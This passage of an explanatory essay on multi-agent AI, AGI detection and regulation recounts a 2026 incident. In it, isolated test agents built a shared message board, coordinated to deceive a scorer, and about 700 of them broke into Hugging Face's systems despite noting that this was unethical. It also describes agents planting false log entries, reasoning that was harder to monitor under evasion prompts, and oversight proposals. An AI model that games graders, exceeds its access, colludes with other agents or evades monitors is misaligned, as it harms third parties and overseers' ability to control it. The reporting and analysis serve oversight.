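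Llama 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 gave broadly similar results, although Qwen3, which reasons before it answers, sometimes got stuck reasoning endlessly about the other players. A small version of Llama mostly failed. Riedl used only one task and didn't compare the groups with a single player. He also warns against treating synergy as a sign of thought or consciousness, because it arises in much simpler systems.

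Still, the players are close to non-agentic models, since each only has to read feedback and reply with a number. They coordinated without exchanging messages, and adding one instruction changed how they coordinated. But the group didn't acquire a goal of its own, because every player's prompt already contained the goal.

### 1,200 agents that should have worked alone

In July 2026 a much larger group did take up aims that nobody had given it. The fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the records.

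On July 7 OpenAI restarted a set of cybersecurity tests and began launching tens of thousands of agents in parallel. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other. Many of the tasks were impossible, but the people running the tests didn't know this. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed came from those 198.

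On the evening of July 8, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could find it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board to send each other more than 70,000 messages and files.

Most of the agents had the same goal, to get a passing score on a task they couldn't do. Within hours they had found a way to work out the secret string for any task without breaking in. But they had read a published paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the string, so they set out to deceive it. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents gained nothing by continuing after the first day, when they could have handed in their answers.

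Some agents soon began to manage the work of others. About ten hours after the board appeared, a new agent arrived with the same task as the agent that had started the board, which passed on its notes, and a much larger compute budget. The new agent wrote in its reasoning that it should build a way to delegate and "not own everything". It then sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Other agents delegated parts of their own assignments in turn. When Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

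The agents developed conventions as they needed them. An agent could claim ownership of a shared resource, ask the others to hold off, or veto a plan. Two agents separately invented personal mailboxes, and the idea then spread. After some cases of mistaken identity, a few agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. The system often worked badly. Agents overwrote each other's work, and one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal, then went ahead when nobody replied.

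Some experiments would probably ruin the chances of whichever agent ran them. Coordinators appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One hesitant agent noted that its "gut" was against volunteering, then concluded that the total benefit justified the sacrifice.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project. Some agents hoped that files there would show how the scorer worked. On July 11, after one of them found a way in, the share of active agents taking part rose from about 20% to more than 90% within hours. About 700 took part in all. They specialised in different parts of the intrusion, ran their own code on dozens of servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Many noted in their reasoning that this was outside their task or unethical, but carried on. A few refused and left the board.

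### How people found out

Early on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended these agents' runs, but they don't know which. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. OpenAI only began stopping the tests on July 19, about 11 days after the first message on the board.

People had seen parts of it much earlier. Agents had been leaving each other notes during training since May 12. The table combines the timeline in OpenAI's technical report with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

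| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders who later handled the July 5 incident |
| June 27 | A security alert led responders to a test whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | OpenAI investigated an outage that agents had caused | Engineers rebuilt the affected service, which erased the board, and tests resumed on July 7 |
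| July 13–16 | Hugging Face found an intruder in its systems | It shut the intruder out and told the public, without knowing whose agents they were |
| July 19 | An alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on its own systems | OpenAI began to stop the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | The two companies compared evidence and connected the cases |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reasonably emphasises the early rows. The responders on June 27 knew that the agents were communicating but didn't realise that this mattered. Hugging Face, by contrast, recognised within days that an autonomous system of AI agents was behind the intrusion, and used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded actions, but couldn't tell which model was involved. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning,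 which was not running on these tests, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach.

### The limits of the inquiry

Wijk and colleagues agreed on seven questions with OpenAI, including one that OpenAI had asked them to add. OpenAI set the period, and nearly all the evidence they studied comes from July 7 to 13. They didn't examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it fitted a wider pattern, or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, though they say it withheld nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free computation.

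The amount of text was a bigger problem. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. It made mistakes that the investigators took some time to catch, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. They can't rule out that it misled them. About 7% of the transcripts also contained false entries that the agents had planted, although the ones the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

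The basic counts are probably accurate, since they come mostly from the message board itself. Claims about why the agents acted as they did, and impressions of how well organised they were, deserve less confidence.

### Whether the board was an agent

List's definition gives some reason to treat the board as a group agent. It had a shared aim and shared beliefs about the world, including the false belief about the scorer. It also moved hundreds of agents from one project to another in a morning.

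But one can explain most of this without a group mind. Nearly every agent wanted a way to pass its own task, and a general method of cheating would have helped them all. The sacrifices are better evidence of a group mind, because an agent that cared only about its own score had no reason to make them. But many volunteers had little to lose, because they thought they could no longer pass their own tasks. The agent that first suggested one type of experiment prepared to run it, then backed out minutes before the end because the risk to its own task was too great. OpenAI concluded that the swarm "was not a perfectly coherent intelligence".

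The group's members were agents from the start. About 95% of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised contact began as a generalisation of that training, and it found that both this contact and elaborate cheating became more common over one of the training runs behind the model. The incident therefore shows that trained agents can combine without anyone planning it, but not that agency can arise from parts that lack it. A model that only answers when called would not have spent days on an impossible task or looked for help unless its scaffold made it do so.

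The incident also shows unusually clearly how goals spread between agents. One agent stopped because it judged that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one took this as permission. The first agent got its goal from a written instruction, as it would from a user, but the instruction came from another agent.

The software around the agents also made a large difference. OpenAI had run these tests without the instructions and safeguards that it gives to customers. In later tests of the same kind, ChatGPT's ordinary scaffold and instructions could reduce the rate at which a model tried to compromise the systems around it by a factor of more than 100.

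## Whether people would notice

OpenAI's staff saw signs of the July message board for weeks before anyone stopped it, although OpenAI owned the agents and had records of their work. A network with no single owner would be harder to spot. But someone might still notice, because large systems cost a lot to run, outsiders constantly test new models, and companies like to announce success. How much these factors help depends on what people have failed to notice: that a system exists, what it can do, or that it deserves to be called general intelligence.

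### A system nobody knows is running

The best protection against a large system going unnoticed is the cost of running it. The run that solved the Navier–Stokes problem used 130 billion tokens. OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists prices of $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. At those prices, 130 billion tokens would cost between $1.3 million and $6.5 million, though the run used a stronger, unreleased model, so its real cost may have been quite different. The run lasted 88 hours, and operating a system of that size all year would cost about 100 times as much, or $130 million to $650 million. Few companies could spend that much without someone in the finance department asking what it was for.

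This protection is much weaker when many customers split the cost. If a thousand firms each ran a thousandth of such a network, each would pay between $130,000 and $650,000 a year. A large firm could easily treat that as ordinary software spending, and nobody would see the total. The price is also low for the amount of thinking involved. Patel calculates that a person thinking eight hours a day would need about 4,000 years to get through 130 billion tokens, so even at the higher price, a year of such thinking costs about $1,600. If costs fall fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the 130 billion tokens that now cost $6.5 million will cost about $25,000 in four years.

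A model's provider might also notice a network from the requests it receives. OpenAI now runs automatic checks on the reasoning and actions of Astra-class models while customers use them, and stops activity that looks unauthorised. These checks suit cases like the July attack, where the agents were doing things nobody had permitted, but in a patchwork each agent may be doing exactly what its customer asked for. Some business customers can also have OpenAI keep none of their data, and a firm that runs an open model on its own computers sends the model's developer nothing. OpenAI is testing a method called Private Safety Processing, which it hopes will strengthen monitoring without sacrificing customers' privacy.

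One company probably couldn't run a general intelligence for long without knowing that it was running something large. A general intelligence could more plausibly go unnoticed if it were a network of agents with different owners, who each knew about some of the agents but not the whole network.

### Abilities that turn up after release

OpenAI announced Astra with results from about 40 tests, including one on transcribing printed string quartets. Within weeks, users found that Astra could also break historical ciphers, which none of those tests had covered.

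According to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026), Carter Church, an engineer at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne, gave Astra a blurry 1969 reproduction of a coded briefing sent to one of Napoleon's generals in 1809. The model transcribed the marks and then broke the code, tasks that different specialists normally do. Someone who had tested it separately on old handwriting and on codes might still not have predicted the result. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) describes amateur and professional codebreakers who call AI a turning point, though some are sorry to see old puzzles solved so easily.

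Some apparent late discoveries are mistaken. Schneier (2026) reported in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had solved a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes, and a reader promptly linked to an attempted refutation. The solution to a short cipher can be hard to confirm because more than one key may turn it into sensible text.

The ciphers are good evidence that tests before release miss abilities, and equally good evidence that a popular model doesn't keep them hidden for long. If $N$ people use a system, and each has a small chance $q$ of trying a certain kind of task on any given day, the average wait until somebody tries it is about

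$$\frac{1}{Nq}$$

days. ChatGPT has about a billion users. Even if the daily chance for each of them is only one in 10 billion, someone will try the task within about 10 days on average. But an ability that appears only when thousands of agents work together is out of reach for most users. Suppose 100 organisations can afford the experiment, and each has a daily chance of one in 100,000 of trying the right arrangement. The average wait is then 1,000 days. These numbers are invented, but they show why the expensive and unusual combinations are the ones most likely to go unexplored. A trading firm that did find one might also prefer not to tell anyone.

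When people discover an ability late, it can be hard to say how long it has existed. In an October interview, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), John Collison asked OpenAI's chief executive why AI models had taken a year to find serious flaws in the programming language PHP. Part of the answer was that the models had kept improving. So the delay doesn't show that earlier models could have found the flaws if asked.

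Testing works better when people know which danger they are looking for. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI removed the model's safeguards and had its own staff and outside experts test its hacking skill. They found that Astra could exploit unknown flaws in well-protected browsers, and in one test it discovered two new flaws that nobody had asked about. OpenAI concluded that, with this new ability, Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous abilities.

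Combinations are harder to test thoroughly. ARC Prize spent between about $17,000 and $50,000 on each of its runs of Astra. Twenty different agents can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. At $19,000 a test, testing every pair would cost about $3.6 million and testing every group of three would cost nearly $22 million, even if each combination were organised in only one way. Testers therefore have to guess which combinations matter. Noam Brown of OpenAI told Patel that there isn't very good science yet on how performance grows with thousands of agents.

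Testers also have to guess which instructions to use. In an interview that 卜 summarises in *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the written "skills" his staff had built up during the year to show the model the right way to do things had made its work worse. A tester who kept using them would have underestimated Astra. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests where it was asked to evade monitoring, so one way to catch a surprising ability early is becoming less effective.

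### The missing fire alarm

People can know all about a system, including its test results, and still disagree about what it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave the best-known reason to expect this in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017).

His argument begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Students responded to the smoke 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who ignored it. Each person checks how the others are reacting, and the others are all trying to look calm. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, since most alarms are false. But when it rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish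 for leaving.

Yudkowsky expected AI to show many signs of progress but give no clear warning that AGI was close. An impressive result can always mean that the task was easier than people had thought. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, researchers mostly learned that a machine can play excellent chess without general methods. He didn't think experts could provide the warning either. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. At one conference, after a panel had been agreeing that AGI was far off, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two people gave tentative answers.

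MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quoted his warning that people who wait for a signal will, in the average case, not act until "it's essentially over".

This is a strong argument about warnings that AGI is near, but a weaker one about recognising an AGI that already exists, because a working system can provide much more evidence than a trend can. People could also try to build an alarm. One reader of the essay pointed out that we respond to fire alarms because we have practised since childhood, and others suggested asking researchers in advance what would change their minds.

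ARC Prize's experience shows how difficult that is. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, it expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI. Astra then beat the median person on nearly every level. ARC Prize refused to conclude that this proved AGI, which was consistent with its statement at the launch that a top score would not. But anyone who had been waiting for that result as a sign of AGI would have had to choose a different sign.

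### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

The closest thing to a real test of whether people would notice came on September 3, 2026, when OpenAI unveiled Astra. Brockman told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". According to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), he added that people might look back in a couple of years and decide that AGI was created around the time of the launch, perhaps with Astra. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote a few days later that AGI had arrived.

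Brockman stopped short of formally declaring AGI. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes him as calling it a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". OpenAI could now use the term more freely because the contractual consequences attached to it in an earlier agreement with Microsoft no longer applied. In the interview that 卜 describes, Brockman said that most people's threshold for AGI might be crossed by the previous model, by Astra or by the next one. He couldn't narrow it down to one model, even though he had about as much access to the evidence as anyone.

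Neither man was a neutral judge. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, with 400,000 more on the way (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Huang had also already declared AGI's arrival once that year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

Commercial motives make it unlikely that a company would sit on a finished AGI that it wanted to sell. They also make the announcement less informative. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a new model is an AGI, and that a chip seller would announce AGI with probability 0.9 if it were one and 0.6 if it weren't. After the announcement, the chance is

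$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.6} \approx 0.14$$

or 14%. If a cautious tester with nothing to sell would make the same announcement with probability 0.5 for a real AGI and only 0.02 otherwise, hearing it from the tester would raise the chance to about 74%. ARC Prize, the obvious candidate for that role, called Astra meaningful progress and said that it was not claiming AGI.

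Others objected more strongly. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was sure there were trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. He doubted that there would ever be a single test for AGI, because the intelligence has to be general. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney thought there was no stable definition of AGI to judge Astra against. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

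Investors hardly reacted. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, explains that economists would expect a coming burst of growth to show up in real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. A standard formula for the real rate $r$ is

$$r = \rho + \theta g$$

where $\rho$ measures how impatient people are, $g$ is the growth they expect in what they can consume, and $\theta$ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them a higher rate. If $\theta$ is 1 and expected growth rises from 2% to 10% a year, the real rate should rise by eight percentage points.

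Unchanged interest rates suggest that investors don't expect explosive growth soon, but they don't show that Astra lacks general ability, because a generally intelligent system could take years to change the economy. Investors also watch each other at least as closely as students in a smoky room do, so they could all fail to react because nobody else is reacting.

### One model, several verdicts

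A week after the launch, the researchers' organisation AGI Society tried to assess Astra against every kind of proposed AGI test. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, test or threshold, and concluded that no generally accepted test of AGI exists. The proposals it found range from Turing's imitation game, in which a machine must pass as human in conversation, to tests of whether a robot could make coffee or attend university. For several of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence, nobody had tested Astra directly.

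Definitions of AGI also conflict. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026), Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that generality and level of intelligence are separate. He considers a pocket calculator superhuman but narrow, whereas people could ask the early language models to do almost anything, which made them general even though they were barely articulate. He thinks AGI arrived with those models, as he and Peter Norvig wrote in 2023. Joscha Bach, who has worked on AGI since before companies took up the term, wants a system that learns and reasons much better than people while having read far less. Ben Goertzel, another AGI pioneer, used Astra and found that it only did things he could do himself, though it did them faster, and he thinks it still lacks a creative spark.

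| Whose criterion | What it asks for | How Astra stands |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas | Open-ended ability through language | Meets it, as did models of 2023 |
| OpenAI's charter | Autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work | Completed about a fifth of the projects in the Remote Labor Index |
| ARC Prize | Ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person | Shown only for one set of games |
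| Bach | Better learning and reasoning than ours from less data | Doesn't meet it |

All of this concerns one model with a known release date, and everyone could see much the same published scores. Better measurement would help with the middle two rows, but it would not make Bach and Agüera y Arcas agree.

Even small changes in wording affect how people judge AI progress. Yudkowsky cites a survey that asked 352 AI researchers when there would be an even chance that machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Their average answer was 121 years. A random subset was asked about every *task* instead, and their average answer was 44 years. One reader suspected that the estimate for occupations was longer because that question followed a series of questions about particular jobs, each of which pushed the answer further back.

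### Ten tasks agreed in advance

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who doubts that language models are enough for general intelligence, and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, have come closest to creating a test that would alert people to its arrival. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (December 2024), they agreed on ten tasks and a panel of judges, and agreed that success at eight of the tasks would be strong evidence of generality.

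Ordinary adults can do some of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film or learning almost any new video game within hours. Two require an expert's skill: writing a persuasive legal brief without invented cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert customer. The hardest include writing a Pulitzer-standard book and making a Nobel-standard discovery with little or no human help. If AI can do eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000. At those odds, Brundage breaks even only if his chance of winning is about 91%.

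On the day of Astra's release, Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, wrote that no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten, as far as he knew. That count could soon look dated. Astra's results on unfamiliar games are at least relevant to the video game task. Within days, OpenAI also announced the Navier–Stokes proof, which bears on the task about discoveries, and Astra translated it into a form that a computer could check, which bears on another. (That task requires success on 20 papers out of 20, so one proof isn't enough.)

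The Navier–Stokes case also raises the question of what counts as one system. An unreleased model found the proof, and Astra formalised it. AGI Society warns that abilities spread over several AI systems are not necessarily abilities of Astra. That is right, but a patchwork AGI would consist of such abilities, and a tester who credits each one only to the model that supplied it will not find the patchwork, however capable it becomes.

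Marcus and Brundage handle this more flexibly. They rule out ten completely separate systems and anything built only for one task, but allow some tailoring, up to roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work per task. An orchestrator that sent each task to a different specialist would be a borderline case. The judges may take months to decide and have discretion to say how general the winning system is.

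Those rules let the panel count a task as feasible even if nobody has done it, so the panel could decide in 2028 that the technology had met the bet's criteria in 2027. Agüera y Arcas already dates AGI to several years earlier. Historians may end up with a different date for each definition. For most definitions, people will learn that a system qualified only after it has been in use for some time, which makes it hard to have precautions in place on the day it qualifies.

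### Signs of ability in a network

People can monitor a network of agents before it qualifies as AGI. Tomašev and colleagues propose looking for tasks that groups of agents routinely solve but no member can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. They would also track the hardest tasks the most capable groups can do.

Breadth is the hardest part of this criterion to meet, because the trip booker already does something that none of its parts can do alone. The best single member should also get the same tools and token budget as the group when the two are compared, as in the experiments by Kim and colleagues.

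They would also measure how quickly new collaborations produce new kinds of ability. They should count these discoveries per collaboration tried, because a raw count could mislead. Twenty agents can form 190 pairs and 40 can form 780, so doubling the number of agents would roughly quadruple the discoveries even if each pair were no more likely to succeed.

The remaining sign is the pattern of messages between agents. Most agents would presumably deal with whoever suits the current job. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for stable clusters whose members exchange a lot of information, which they call "intelligence cores". For example, five agents might send 900 of every 1,000 messages to each other for months while the agents around them keep changing partners. A company's payroll agents might do the same, but a cluster would be worth investigating if it were also solving new kinds of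 problem or gathering money and computing power.

This is harder to track among agents than in a human social network, because an owner can delete an agent and start an identical copy, and agents can create helpers of their own. A capable network might also learn to stay just below any fixed threshold. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want monitors to keep some of their measures secret, as auditors do, and to watch trends as well as thresholds. Trends are also more useful to watch than thresholds if a change in coordination too small for ordinary tests to detect could have large effects, as in Imas and colleagues' model of firms.

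Nobody currently has all the data. A model's provider sees the requests sent to its own models, unless the customer has opted out of storage, but it doesn't see what a rival's model does with the answers. The company that runs an orchestrator knows which tasks succeeded and which agents it paid, but it may know nothing about how an outside agent did the work or whether that agent hired others. Payment firms and the operators of agent directories could map who deals with whom, but they couldn't tell whether the work was any good. Cloud companies mainly see how much computing each customer buys.

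Tomašev and colleagues would combine much of this in a marketplace for agents, with tamper-proof logs and several independent bodies that have the power to investigate and intervene. Only approved overseers and automatic monitors would have access to the most sensitive information. This could work for agents whose owners want to trade there, but companies would have to reveal a good deal about their business, and an owner with something to hide could trade elsewhere.

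### Who has to look

The law requires companies that train models to do most of the checking. Someone who connects existing models without training any has to do much less.

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide the most capable models must test them for systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than $10^{25}$ operations. This threshold applies to each model separately, and connecting models through their normal interfaces doesn't add to their training operations. Ten models that took $5 \times 10^{24}$ operations each would all fall below the threshold, although their combined training was five times as large as the threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, including its autonomy and its access to tools, but this power also applies to individual models.

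Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that changes somebody else's model takes on the duties of a model provider, as a rule of thumb, only if the change uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, that means more than $10^{25}$ operations of further training. Writing an orchestrator, a memory and 500 prompts requires no further training, so a company that does this stays below the threshold.

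The assembler does count as the provider of an AI *system* if it sells the result or puts it into service under its own name. Its duties then depend mainly on the system's purpose. If the system screens job applicants or decides who can have a loan, the Act's high-risk rules require risk management, documentation, logs, human oversight and tests of accuracy. The same duties fall on anyone who adapts a general system to such a purpose. If the system books holidays, the main duty is to make sure people know they are dealing with AI.

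This approach suits a product with a definite use better than a general system, because the more things a system can do, the less people can learn about it from its stated purpose. When different firms own the parts of a network, each firm is responsible for its own system and none provides the whole network.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also depends on training. It applies to developers who have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than $10^{26}$ operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with revenue above $500 million a year. A firm that only connects models isn't covered, no matter how capable the result is. The developer of a model inside the network would have to report certain critical incidents involving it, normally within 15 days, but would first have to find out about them. The state must also accept such reports from the public, so the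 firm that connected the models could send one voluntarily. Starting in 2027, a state agency must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, which would be a good time to consider systems that involve no new training.

Company policies are somewhat broader. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covers agentic systems that substantially advance what AI can do, even those OpenAI uses only internally. If OpenAI built such a system from its old models, the framework would require a new assessment. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required one when six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated. Such policies can also lead to action without agreement on AGI, as when OpenAI added safeguards because Astra had reached its Critical level for hacking.

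But each policy binds only the company that wrote it. OpenAI can assess Astra with the tools and scaffolds it expects customers to use, but it can't assess a network that a customer will build next year from Astra, a Chinese open model and 300 small specialists. Neither the EU Act nor SB 53 requires the customer to test that network for general ability.

Ordinary negligence law may still make the customer pay for damage, which gives the customer some reason to look. Tomašev and colleagues propose to strengthen that reason with compulsory insurance in agent markets, with premiums that depend on the risk. An insurer that had to cover damage from a whole network would want to know what the network could do, and could refuse to insure one that nobody had tested. This would help most with networks that a company built on purpose, because no one would take out a policy for one that formed by accident.
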